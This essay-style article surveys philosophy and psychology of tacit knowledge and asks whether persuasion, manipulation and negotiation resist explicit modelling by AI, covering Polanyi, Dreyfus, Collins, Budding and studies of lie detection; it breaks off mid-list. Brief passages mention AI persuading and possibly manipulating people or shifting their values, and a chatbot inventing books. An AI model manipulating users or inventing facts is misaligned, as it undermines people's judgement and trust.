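# Tacit knowledge and AI: whether persuasion, manipulation and other social skills resist explicit modelling

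## What tacit knowledge is and what is claimed about social skill

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can use but cannot fully put into words. The usual example is knowing how to ride a bicycle. Explicit knowledge has been stated in words, rules or formulas that another person or a computer program can follow, such as a recipe or a tax table. The difference matters for computing because a conventional program is a written set of instructions, and nobody can write instructions for a task they cannot describe. People who persuade, bargain, court or read others well often cannot say how they do it, so social skill is often cited as work that machines will not easily take over. That inference involves several steps, some weaker than others.

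### Knowing how and being able to tell

The term goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He had already set out the reasoning in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), using the example of a cyclist, who keeps his balance by coordinating a complex pattern of muscular acts but may have no idea, or quite the wrong idea, what those acts are. Polanyi's explanation was that a person attends to the whole performance and merely relies on its parts, so the parts stay in the background and are hard to report. A cyclist who concentrated entirely on the separate movements could not ride at all.

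Some of Polanyi's examples were social from the start. He noted that people read moods in a face but can name the signs they rely on only vaguely. They recognize a friend at a glance, even though any description they could give would fit millions of strangers. The British police of the time kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, though the picture served as only one clue among others. Polanyi also relied on an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon came to expect a shock after those syllables, but when asked which syllables preceded it, they named the wrong ones.

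The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had already argued against the idea that skill consists in knowing facts. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he knows. The opponent memorises them and can recite them on demand, but he still plays badly. He does not see which maxim fits the position, or he sees it and cannot work out how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others would not help, since he would have to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle's examples of knowing how include cooking omelettes and persuading juries.

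Ryle still thought that skill could be described. When someone regularly succeeds at something, he wrote, it is always possible "in principle, if not in practice" to explain why. Cookery books exist because somebody extracted principles from what good cooks do. He thought such principles were useful to learners but mostly unnecessary for people who already have the skill.

Some philosophers reply that know-how is knowledge of facts after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a problem for this view. An instructor points at someone swimming and correctly tells a non-swimmer that this is a way to swim. The non-swimmer has learned a fact about how to swim but still cannot do it. Defenders therefore add that one has to grasp the fact in a practical way. One of them, Carlotta Pavese, models this practical grasp on computer programs, which break a task down into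 the smallest operations that a system can already perform. Whichever side is right, the comparison helps show that whether a set of rules suffices depends on who or what has to follow it. A recipe that says to stop when the butter has browned is enough only for a cook who can recognise browned butter.

The MIT economist David Autor turned Polanyi's remark into a claim about what engineers can program. Writing before large language models existed, Autor (2014) pointed out in *Polanyi’s Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* that a programmer must first understand every step of a task and then write the steps down. This is possible for multiplication and payroll, but not for breaking an egg over a bowl, recognising a bird from a fleeting glimpse or, to use his example, writing a persuasive paragraph. He called the obstacle "Polanyi's paradox" and used it to explain why computers had taken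 over so much clerical and production work while employment grew in managerial jobs at one end and in cleaning and care at the other. He named persuasion among the professional and managerial tasks that had proved stubbornly hard to computerise.

### Four claims that people run together

The statement that social skill is tacit, and therefore out of a machine's reach, can mean any of these:

1. Skilled people cannot fully say how they do it.
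2. Nobody can state rules that suffice to do it.
3. No machine can acquire it, even by learning.
4. A machine without it would be limited among people.

Each of them can be true while the next is false.

Even if skilled people cannot say what they know, somebody else may be able to. Lazarus and McCleary's subjects could not name the syllables that announced a shock, but the experimenters had chosen those syllables and could have written them down. Polanyi accepted the general point. He agreed that motion studies can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, and that somebody may find out how cyclists balance; his claim was that people could ride before anyone had found out. He did think such studies were always incomplete, because the learner still has to discover the knack of putting the fragments together. He went further about science in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), where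 he held that no rules can account for the way a researcher hits on a good idea. That claim is about what anyone can state, not just the researcher, so it needs its own argument. Preston (2022) argues that Polanyi was wrong to see a common pattern in all the problems to which he applied his theory. If so, a good case about bicycles or scientific discovery gives us little reason to conclude the same about juries.

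Face recognition is the standard counterexample to the claim that machines cannot do what people cannot state as rules. People cannot explain how they recognise a face, and no one has written a description that could replace the skill. Neural networks in phones and at passport gates can recognise faces because engineers trained them on many photographs instead of giving them a description. Autor explained the principle with a chair. If a programmer defines a chair by its legs, seat and back, the program will miss chairs without backs, and if he makes the back optional, it will accept tables. A learning program instead works out from labelled pictures which features make the label "chair" more likely. Autor added in a footnote that such a program cannot produce an explanation of its decisions for its programmers, so a machine can acquire a skill from people without anyone putting it into words.

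The face case defeats an inference, but it does not show that a machine can learn every tacit skill. Autor was doubtful in 2014. He found that learning systems were "uncannily accurate at times" but typically only so-so, and he reported that some computer scientists suspected they would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. He noted that a chair is something made for a person to sit on, and a purpose may be hard to infer from any number of pictures. A defence of the third claim for social skill needs a similar argument, one that identifies something in the skill that examples do not convey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the sociologist Harry Collins both offered candidates for this.

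A skill that no machine could learn might still be unnecessary. Autor used the term environmental control for changing the surroundings so that the missing ability no longer matters. Warehouse robots in 2014 could not pick a single item off a shelf, so the firm Kiva Systems had them carry whole shelves to human pickers. The same approach can work for social skills. A seller who takes sealed bids through a web form does not need to read faces, and a mediocre persuader can compensate by writing to a million people. The fourth claim can also be true where the third is false, since a machine that could learn to read people but has not yet done so will be limited until it does.

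### A used car

Suppose a seller will take no less than 8,000 for a car and a buyer will pay up to 10,000. Any price between the two leaves both better off. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 8,000 and the buyer gains 10,000 − *p*. The gains always add up to 2,000, and they haggle over how to divide it. A program given both limits can calculate the two gains at any price with two subtractions.

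The buyer knows only his own limit. Suppose he thinks the seller's is equally likely to lie anywhere from 7,000 to 10,000, and he can make one final offer. The chance that the seller accepts an offer *p* is (*p* − 7,000)/3,000, so the buyer's expected gain is that fraction times (10,000 − *p*), which is largest at 8,500. This is still explicit modelling, which represents the skill as stated variables and rules. Now suppose the buyer mentions a low figure in passing and the seller hesitates before answering. A perceptive buyer takes the hesitation to mean that the seller's limit is close to 8,000, somewhere between 7,800 and 8,200. He offers 8,200 and saves 300 compared with the formula's offer of 8,500. If the seller had sounded firm, and the buyer had put the limit between 8,800 and 9,200, he would have offered 9,200 and gained 800 on a deal that an offer of 8,500 would have lost.

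Once the buyer has a range, the arithmetic is trivial again. The formula does not cover the step from a pause of a second and a half to "between 7,800 and 8,200", which is what people have in mind when they call bargaining tacit. This step is a fairly small part of the calculation, but it determines who gets the money.

The car sale also shows why social skill might be harder to model than face recognition. A face does not change to defeat recognition, but a seller who suspects that buyers listen for pauses can pause on purpose, or answer at once whatever he feels. The rule that linked pauses to limits then stops working for the buyer who relied on it. Norms are also local, so a silence that signals weakness in one market may be ordinary good manners in another, and the same low opening offer can be the expected first move or an insult. Feedback is poor as well. The buyer who paid 8,500 never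 learns that the seller would have accepted 8,000, and if the seller had walked off, the cause might have been the price, the buyer's manner or a phone call from home. A negotiator may therefore repeat a mistake for twenty years, whereas someone learning to tell birds apart can check each guess in a book.

Stating a social tactic can also spoil it. A performer who thinks about his technique may lose it, as Polanyi's cyclist would, and the other party discounts a technique they recognise. For example, "I'll have to ask my manager" works much better on a customer who has never read about it. A rule for social success that is accurate when published can therefore become worthless once enough people have read it. A learner with enough recent examples might keep up with these changes, but we cannot simply assume that what holds for recognising faces also holds for social skill.

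### Persuasion, manipulation and seduction

"Social skill" covers activities that affect the other person in different ways. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon defines persuasion as changing someone's mind by giving reasons that they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses the person's judgement or exploits its weak points. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes the two by deceit and complains that people often conflate them; pressure also counts as manipulation. A seller who hands over the service history is persuading, but he is manipulating if he invents a rival buyer. Seduction, in the ordinary romantic sense, means awakening desire or attachment in someone, and it works more through attraction and trust than through argument. It can be sincere, but it becomes manipulation when one party feigns the feeling to get something, such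 as money.

Studies do not always draw these distinctions. An experiment that measures how far someone's opinion moved does not separate sound arguments from effective falsehoods, so "persuasion" in such work often covers both. The activities probably also differ in how much of the skill is tacit. A transcript preserves a lawyer's reasons even if it loses her timing, but a transcript of two people falling for each other over dinner may contain almost nothing that explains the attraction. Findings about arguing by text therefore may not apply to courtship in person.

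### How a language model learns

A large language model is a neural network, a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody writes rules of conversation into it. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text. Given the words "the lowest I could go is", the network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training procedure then shifts the numbers slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. This is repeated across the whole body of text, which includes sales pitches, love letters, quarrels and apologies. Regularities that help with the prediction tend to end up in the numbers, whether or not anyone has ever named them. Developers then tune the model further in post-training, which is how, as Simon puts it, AI firms shape a model's behaviour. They show it examples of good replies, or let it produce several and reward the better ones.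 Users can also give the finished model explicit instructions, such as to be brief or to stick to facts. But developers can reward a persuasive reply without knowing what made it persuasive, as long as they can tell that it was, for example by asking people for their opinion before and after they read it.

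## Philosophical arguments on whether machines can have tacit knowledge

### Dreyfus on rules and bodies

In 1972 the Berkeley philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do*. At the time, researchers built AI mostly by writing rules for a machine to follow, and Dreyfus argued that this could never produce everyday human skill.

His argument starts from the body. People are involved in the situations they deal with and bring needs and habits to them, so some things strike them as important straight away. At a party, a hungry guest notices the food and a shy one notices the door, without first listing everything in the room and working out what matters. A program has no needs, so someone has to tell it which facts are relevant.

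A rule is useful only to someone who can recognise the situations it covers. A negotiator told to press harder when the other side hesitates must be able to tell hesitation from a pause to read a document. A second rule for recognising hesitation would also have to be applied, which leads back to Ryle's regress. Dreyfus held that in people the regress stops in practice, because they have learned to respond in certain ways without needing a rule. In a program, it can stop only at facts so simple that they need no interpretation, such as which square a bishop stands on. Dreyfus denied that everyday life divides into such facts, and concluded that rule-based AI would work in games and other closed domains but fail outside them.

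He did not deny that a skilled body obeys the laws of physics, but he argued that even if a formula fits a cyclist's balance, the cyclist does not balance by using it. The planets likewise move according to equations without solving them.

Harry Collins recalls in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024) that Dreyfus became notorious for predicting that no computer would beat a grandmaster. He thought grandmasters took in the board as a whole, while a program had to search through moves and replies that multiply far too fast to follow to the end. Programs won by searching a little further ahead and estimating the strength of the positions they reached. Collins defends Dreyfus by arguing that these machines did not play as people do. He may be right, but accepting this defence means giving up most of what made the argument interesting. If a program can beat a grandmaster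 without seeing the board as a grandmaster does, another program might persuade a jury without seeing the jury as a good lawyer does.

The regress argument has little force against neural networks. A language model contains no written rule about hesitation, so it doesn't need to know when to apply one. The computer running it does follow rules, but these are for multiplying and adding numbers and take no judgement to apply. Mihály Héder (2026), in *Knowing your robot*, adds that program code expresses what the programmer knows, not what the machine knows, and compares saying that a robot follows explicit instructions to saying that an insect follows its DNA. He calls autonomous robots tacit knowers, at least on the level of animals, partly because they coordinate their behaviour from one centre and can explain little or nothing of how they do it. He takes this standard from Polanyi, who also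 applied it to amoebas, so a machine that meets it may still be far from having social skills such as knowing how to console a widow.

Dreyfus's argument about the body has lasted better. In the introduction to the 1992 reissue of his book, he applied it to neural networks. Any set of examples can be generalised in many ways, and he argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their sense of what is relevant, which in his view came from human needs and a human-like body. Collins offers a possible answer, which he calls implicit supervision. A network that learns English finds patterns that people have already put there. Somebody who writes that the seller paused, and leaves out the colour of his shirt, has made a judgement of relevance that Dreyfus thought a machine could not make. The model can learn from millions of these judgements without having a body, but it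 also depends on them. When a car buyer types "he paused when I said 8,000" into a chatbot, he has already noticed the pause and picked it out as relevant. A machine that listened to the seller directly would have to detect the pause on its own.

### Stanley and Williamson on knowing how

Dreyfus and Ryle both assumed that skill differs from knowledge of facts. In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They relied partly on grammar. Someone who knows where to find a taxi knows, of some place, that he can find one there. "Knows how to" has the same form, so someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for him to do it. With cases like the non-swimmer's in mind, they added that the rider has to think of this way practically.

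They also rejected the regress, which assumes that using a piece of knowledge means first calling it to mind, as a separate act that takes skill of its own. But when people turn a knob to open a door, they use their knowledge that turning it opens the door, without reciting this to themselves. The same could be true of a negotiator who knows a rule about hesitation.

Stanley and Williamson's view that know-how is knowledge of facts helps Dreyfus's opponents less than it seems to. They explain how a skilled person can possess a fact, but they do not claim that anyone can write it out in full. The fact may be that *this* is how to soften a refusal, where "this" refers to something the speaker can only demonstrate. Even if all know-how is knowledge of facts, it can still be true that the skilled cannot fully say how they do it (claim 1) and that nobody can state sufficient rules (claim 2).

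In *LLMs and practical knowledge*, Barry Smith (2024) takes the older view that people show know-how in action and that no set of propositions or rules captures it. One of his examples is the English "th", which is voiced in "this" and voiceless in "thing". Speakers make this distinction without effort, and few know they are making it. The example illustrates claim 1 well but counts against claim 2, since Smith himself states the distinction, and phoneticians can do the same for much of pronunciation. Neither side in this dispute can tell from the nature of know-how alone whether a given social skill will turn out to be like the "th" or like softening a refusal.

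### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it is tacit. He thinks philosophers have been wrong to treat it as one thing.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken only because of the relations between people, as when someone keeps a secret or does not realise what a colleague needs to be told. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of an early gas laser. Scientists who built one from the circuit diagram put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame above the electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, which gave it the low inductance the laser needed. People could follow the habit without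 knowing the reason for it, which became widely known and was written down only later. Much sales technique is probably tacit in the same way.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the limits of human bodies and brains. Collins holds that physics could fully explain how to balance on a bicycle, and that a fast enough machine could use the explanation while riding, but people cannot calculate fast enough to do so. He therefore sees no barrier in principle to machines doing what people do with either relational or somatic knowledge.

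Collins argues that machines cannot have collective tacit knowledge. This knowledge belongs to a society, which keeps changing it, and individuals get it by living among the people who have it. Riding a bicycle in traffic takes collective tacit knowledge as well as balance, because a cyclist has to know what drivers in that city expect of each other. Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch made a related distinction between a salute and a greeting. A soldier can salute by making the same movement every time, but a greeting, like most of what people call social skill, has to change with the occasion, because the same words and gestures in the wrong place may come across as a joke, an insult or a sign of madness.

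In Collins's best-documented case, he sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it "professionally done", but they all chose to ignore it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's authors mostly cited each other, and the paper looked to them like a typical cranky attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne treat nearly all of these judgements as tacit. That seems too strong, since the physicists gave most of the reasons themselves and a program could check several of them. The physicists did not state how much weight each reason deserved or when to consider an odd idea anyway, though one acknowledged that he risked missing an unknown Einstein.

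In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), Collins applied this to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He argued that no computer would be fluent in a natural language, or pass a demanding version of the Turing test, unless it was fully embedded in human society, and that gradual improvements to existing techniques would not embed it. Language models have since become fluent without being embedded in the sense he meant. By 2024 Collins was acknowledging their "startling improvements in language handling" and criticising them on other grounds. He now says that neural networks come closer to socialisation than any earlier AI because they can pick up new usage from changing text, while older programs were stuck with the rules programmers gave them. But he thinks they are still socialised by the internet rather than by a society.

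### Learning from a society's text

Some of the best evidence against Collins on this point comes from his own career. He spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists without becoming one, and he learned their field mainly by talking to them. He calls the result interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to carry it out. He tests for it with the Imitation Game, in which a member of one group tries to pass as a member of another under questioning, and he reports that he twice passed quite convincingly as a gravitational-wave physicist. He argues that "language contains practice", so that thorough immersion in a group's talk can make someone indistinguishable from a member, at least in conversation. He also considers the body less important than Dreyfus did, because people with severe physical disabilities become fluent by talking with others.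 But if people can gain this fluency through talk, without laboratory work and almost without a body, it is not obvious why a machine could not gain it from an enormous quantity of text.

Collins's main reply is that a language model "is born into a body of text" and not into a society. Children first learn to speak in a family that consistently calls a rattle a rattle. Collins suggests, while admitting that he is speculating, that this teaches them that the world is stable and that statements can be true. School and work later build on this. A language model starts at the point where a child can already read, and it reads conspiracy theorists along with everyone else. Collins argues that even a fully conscious newborn who could read, but who had the whole internet in place of a family, would form no stable picture of the world. He calls post-training retrospective socialisation, in which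 programmers act as surrogate parents.

This would explain why chatbots invent facts. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it credited him with six books. One had the wrong title and date, one apparently did not exist, and two were other people's with the titles altered. But the argument does not explain well why a machine would lack social skill. Collins compares such a system to a psychopath, and some psychopaths are very good at getting what they want from people. He also warns that language models will end up socialising us, slowly pulling our values towards theirs or those of whoever controls them, which would require some ability to influence people.

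Collins and Thorne also reply that the important talk never reaches the text. New knowledge starts in conversation within small groups of experts who trust each other, and models have no access to these conversations. They accept that machines can now, or will soon, handle speech fluently, and they imagine placing one among the gravitational-wave physicists to learn as Collins did. They say it would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, because people learn from talk in a structured order. But they add that Collins lacks that apprenticeship too, and he passed as a physicist. Passing in conversation therefore does not depend on it.

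The point about closed groups is stronger, although it applies to some social skills more than others. People everywhere haggle, apologise and flirt, and they have written about it for centuries. But perhaps only a few people know how to get a proposal past a particular finance director, and none of them has written about it publicly. A model would have to learn that on the job, as a new employee does.

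Training on a society's text differs in one important respect from taking part in that society. Someone who takes part gets answers, is corrected, and changes what others do next, while a model is trained on sentences that other people wrote to each other. On the view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, an essay on Henry Farrell's website, these models resemble print or markets, which give people access to what others have accumulated, more than they resemble members of a society. The distinction is less clear than it was, because post-training adds some correction and released models hold conversations with people. But a machine could still pick up most of what members know without being a member, and to show that it cannot, Collins needs to identify a skill that only members acquire.

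He and Thorne tried to demonstrate one with a version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, one holding a car and the other two holding goats. The host then opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a swap. Swapping raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. In their version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. In April 2025 they put it to 20 language models, all of which advised swapping. They also put it to people, after explaining the original puzzle, and used ten of the 14 replies. All ten raised the possibility that a survivor would prefer the goat, which gives milk and, unlike the car, needs no petrol.

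The comparison slightly overstates the human advantage. Two of the four discarded replies were a bare "yes" and "no" that didn't mention goats, while six of the 20 models were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Gemini, so the models were hardly independent. Still, ten out of 14 people against none of the 20 models is a wide gap, and working out what somebody wants in unusual circumstances is a large part of dealing with people. It is less clear how to interpret the gap. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a variant in which the doors were made of glass, but later got it right. Collins and Thorne think it had absorbed the published discussion of the glass doors, or that someone had corrected it by hand. Yet when Collins made up another variant, in which the goats left droppings on their way into the boxes, ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and they admit that its success is a puzzle. Collins and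 Thorne expect models to solve the apocalypse version too within a year or two of publication, again by absorbing the discussion. If every success counts as absorption, no success on a published problem can count against their view. Only a steady supply of new, unpublished problems could settle the question, and they tested a single problem on models that are now well over a year old.

Collins thinks a machine might be socialised, and so acquire what he says machines lack, if it understood speech and recognised objects and if people brought it up in something like a family.

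### Davies, Budding and the inside of a network

The philosopher Martin Davies proposed a different test in 1990, based on how a system works internally, regardless of how it acquired its abilities. Céline Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) explains that the test distinguishes tacit knowledge of a rule from both explicit knowledge and mere conformity. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and looks it up. With mere conformity, the system's behaviour fits the rule, but the rule may not explain it. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform equally well to a rule about ears and to one about pupils, so its behaviour on those pictures does not show which rule, if either, explains what it does. Davies used "tacit knowledge" for the case in between, where the system contains no written rule but something inside it serves the same function.

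Budding illustrates his three conditions with a small network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin".

- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs must stand for something. The sentences are about the Eiffel Tower or the Brandenburg Gate, so this is easy to meet.
- Causal systematicity: when several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a single mechanism must produce them all. One part of the network should be at work in every answer about the Eiffel Tower. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would give the same answers and fail the condition.
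- Syntactic structure: inputs that are alike in meaning must share some internal property that sends them to the same mechanism. Syntax here has nothing to do with grammar. It refers to the physical features of an input that determine what happens to it.

Davies thought neural networks fail the last of these. They represent a word as a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern shifts with context. "Coffee" in "drinking coffee" produces a slightly different pattern from "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". Because the cases share no single property, nothing guarantees that they all engage the same mechanism, and systematicity fails as well.

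Budding replies that requiring identity is too strict. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with very many dimensions, where words with similar meanings are close together. She argues that the condition was only meant to ensure that similar inputs follow similar paths, and that closeness is enough for this.

Whether they do take the same path is an empirical question, and for evidence she relies on 2022 experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They disrupted a model's internal activity until it no longer answered a factual prompt correctly, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. This pointed to certain layers in the middle of the network. They then changed weights in those layers so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change mostly carried over to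 paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone, whereas if the model had memorised sentences one by one, only the edited sentence should have changed. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it.

Budding calls this preliminary evidence. Some edits failed to spread and others spilled over into unrelated facts. Another group found that edits in other places worked about as well, so the tracing method may not find where a fact is stored. GPT-J, the model she discusses, was also an early one.

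The larger difficulty is that knowledge can be tacit in Davies's sense even when people can easily put it into words. The location of the Eiffel Tower is tacit in this sense because of how the network holds it, but any tourist can state it. Budding's evidence therefore shows that a machine can possess something that works like a rule without anyone having written the rule, but not that a machine has learned a skill that people cannot describe. A social equivalent would be a mechanism that responded to a seller's reluctance however he expressed it. Altering it would change the model's replies to every sign of reluctance and to little else. Such a mechanism would be worth finding, because a system that had only memorised sales patter would respond poorly when a customer said something new.

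### Cheng's claim that tacit knowledge cannot be written down

If researchers found such a mechanism, they might also be able to describe it, and part of the skill would no longer be tacit. Quan Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that they could never describe all of it. The usual explanation of tacit knowledge, which Cheng also finds in Collins's account of cycling, is that there is too much to write down or to compute in time. Cheng thinks the obstacle is structural. In an old Chinese story, Cook Ding carves an ox perfectly. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has just used, which depends on the previous angle of his wrist. These interdependent quantities vary continuously, whereas "if this, then that" rules are separate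 from one another. Conversation has the same structure, since each person continually adjusts to the other.

But mutual dependence does not by itself prevent us from writing something down. Suppose two people at a table each adjust their loudness to the other's. On some scale, Ann speaks at 4 plus half of Bob's level, and Bob speaks at 1 plus half of Ann's:

*a* = 4 + *b*/2 and *b* = 1 + *a*/2.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *a* = 4.5 + *a*/4, so Ann settles at 6 and Bob at 4. These two short equations describe the whole arrangement, including every level in between. Physicists often write down continuous systems of this kind. But a real conversation has thousands of such quantities and nobody knows the equations, so the problem is again that there is too much to write down.

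Cheng also offers a proof by contradiction. If human-readable rules could describe everything a language model does, they would amount to an expert system, the type of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and coding their answers as rules. Expert systems are weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such rules can exist. But only the expert systems that people actually built were shown to be weaker, and a complete set of rules for a language model would be vastly larger than any of them. Interviews with experts did not yield the rules, which is good evidence for claim 1 but only suggestive for claim 2.

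Language models are also awkward for claim 2, because a model is a finite list of numbers together with a program for using them. If it has a skill, someone could in principle print that skill out, and a very patient clerk could do the arithmetic by hand, though he would learn nothing about persuasion by doing so. Cheng can reasonably claim only that no rules a person could read, understand and use will capture the whole skill. That version of claim 2 is still interesting and may well be true.

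Even if Cheng is entirely right, the argument counts against the hope that tacit skills are safe from machines, because it assumes that language models can already do what written rules could not. Cheng compares training to an apprenticeship, with the model's early reading in place of watching the master and its error signal in place of the master saying "wrong". On this account, a machine has to learn the skills that nobody can write down from examples, and it can learn them. Anyone who accepts the structural argument for claim 2 therefore gives up the usual reason for believing claim 3, that no machine can acquire the skill even by learning.

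Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, describe an intermediate case. They study a computer memory that stores linked records, some of which collide at the same address. If the system repairs every collision, it can retrace any path through the records exactly, but it does not rank the paths. If it tolerates collisions, a confidence score appears that is higher for direct routes than for roundabout ones. Making every step explicit destroys the score, much as a pianist falters when he attends to his fingers. Yet the researchers can state mathematically how the score arises. Two of them work for the company that sells a version of the memory, and a memory chip is very different from human social skill, but the example shows that knowledge can follow a law that someone else can write down, even if full scrutiny would destroy that knowledge in use.

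### Smith on conversation

Defending claim 3 requires an argument against learning as well as against rules, and Smith offers one. He and Jobst Landgrebe hold that a statistical model works only if its training data represent the situations it will later face. Complex systems, in which he includes every organism, every family and the New York Stock Exchange, have no regular distribution from which anyone could collect such data. He says the same of every human conversation, because what people say next does not follow from what they said before in any stable pattern. He concludes that no amount of data will ever teach a machine to resolve a dispute or question the witnesses of a road accident.

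People's reactions do change, as when buyers learn to listen for a seller's pauses, and a model trained on last year's conversations may misjudge this year's. But the argument sets too high a standard, because talking well doesn't require predicting the conversation. A mediator cannot predict what an angry couple will say next either. She needs a reply that is good enough for whatever they do say, and if it goes wrong, she can try again a few seconds later. Smith also lists producing and interpreting language among the few intellectual tasks that AI has already shown it can do. To interpret language well, a machine must at least sometimes cope with new sentences in an unplanned order.

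## Studies of people: how much social skill can be put into words

Experiments can partly answer whether skilled people can say what they do. Psychologists can ask people how they do something and compare the answer with what they actually do, or give the answer to beginners and see if it helps.

### Learning to negotiate

Some negotiation skills are easy to put into words. Suppose an employer and a recruit have to agree on a salary and a starting date. Getting the salary she wants is worth 60 points to the recruit, and getting the date she wants is worth 20. For the employer, the date is worth 60 and the salary 20. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 30 + 10 = 40 points. If she gets her salary and he gets his date, each gets 60. Negotiation courses teach people to make this kind of trade, giving way on what matters less to them in return for what matters more. The advice is harder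 to carry out than to state, because neither side can see the other's points and both have a reason to pretend that every issue matters a lot to them.

*Learning Negotiation Skills* (Nadler, Thompson and Van Boven, 2003) compared four ways of teaching people to negotiate. One group was taught principles directly, another learned about the other side's interests, a third compared example cases, and a fourth watched other people negotiate. The observers improved the most but were the least able to state the principles that had helped them, which Nadler and colleagues took as a sign that the observers had acquired tacit knowledge. What people wrote about the task in an essay strongly predicted how well they did in the group that compared cases, but predicted little in the other groups.

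This is good evidence for claim 1, that skilled people cannot fully say how they do it. It is also a little surprising, because the observers had only just learned the skill, so long habit cannot explain why they could not describe it. It does not support claim 2, that nobody can state sufficient rules, because the researchers knew the principles that the observers failed to mention. The experiment also did not show that watching works better than being told, because the group that was taught principles directly did not differ significantly from any other group, including the observers.

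*A Look into the Mind of the Negotiator* (Van Boven and Thompson, 2003) gives slightly stronger evidence for practice over instruction. It examines negotiators' mental models, meaning how people think the parts of a negotiation fit together. Experience-based training was more likely than instruction-based training to give people models like those of negotiators who had reached the best possible deals. After ten weeks of experience-based training, people's models resembled those of successful novices but were more abstract. This abstraction counts somewhat against the idea that knowledge gained from experience cannot be put into words, since textbooks can state abstract principles. However, similar models do not guarantee similar deals, and successful negotiators may have learned their model from the deal they had just made.

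### Catching liars

The observers' improved results in the negotiation study show that they had a real skill. People often credit others with tacit knowledge without checking their results. Someone who "just knows" that a witness is lying, but cannot say how, may have no knowledge at all.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths on the spot, without training or equipment. In a typical study, people judged 16 statements of just under a minute each. On average, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random. They recognised 47% of the lies and believed 61% of the truths. If lies and truths are equally common, an accusation of lying is therefore only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

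Professional experience did not help people detect lies much. The research included 2,842 people whose work was supposed to make them good at it, including police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors. In the 19 studies where such experts and other people judged the same statements, the experts did no better. Some groups scored much higher than average, with the best reaching 73%, but another scored only 31%. The extreme scores came from small samples and the large samples clustered near the average, as we would expect if most of the variation were luck. American courts nonetheless tell jurors to consider a witness's demeanour, and Bond and DePaulo quote a legal scholar who summarised the official view as "lie detecting is what our juries do best".

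The comparison between media is relevant to machines that work with text. People who saw silent video were right about whether someone was lying 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% for sound alone and 54% for sound and picture together. In direct comparisons, people who read a transcript did better than those who watched silent video, and not significantly worse than those who heard the speaker. The evidence isn't conclusive, because only ten comparisons set transcripts against silent video, but it suggests that the little that people can detect comes mostly from the words, and that reading a liar's face, a favourite example of unspoken social skill, adds very little.

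People still have some ability to detect lies. The ability that Bond and DePaulo measured is larger than about 60% of the effects studied in social psychology. Their experiments also excluded most of what people use to detect lies outside the laboratory. Judges had to decide at once about a stranger, and they usually did not know what he stood to gain. When people describe how they discovered a real lie, they rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They usually discovered it days or more later, from physical evidence or from what somebody else told them. A good detective may therefore be good mainly at knowing whom to ask, which she could explain to a trainee.

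One explanation for why people are so bad at detecting lies is that they look for the wrong signs. When a survey in 58 countries asked people how to recognise a liar, the most common answer in 51 of them was that liars avoid your eyes, which is false. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested whether people really judge by this sign. It combined 153 samples to measure how strongly each of 66 cues was related to being called a liar, and found that people mostly did not follow their own theory of how they caught liars. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, avoiding eye contact scored only 0.15, while seeming incompetent scored 0.59 and seeming ambivalent 0.49.

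They were better off for ignoring it. Liars do tend to give fewer details, for example, and judges tended to disbelieve people who gave few details. Hartwig and Bond analysed such matches with the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, which treats accuracy as depending on

- how well the cues predict who is lying,
- how well the cues predict whom the judge will accuse, and
- how closely the judge's use of the cues matches their real value.

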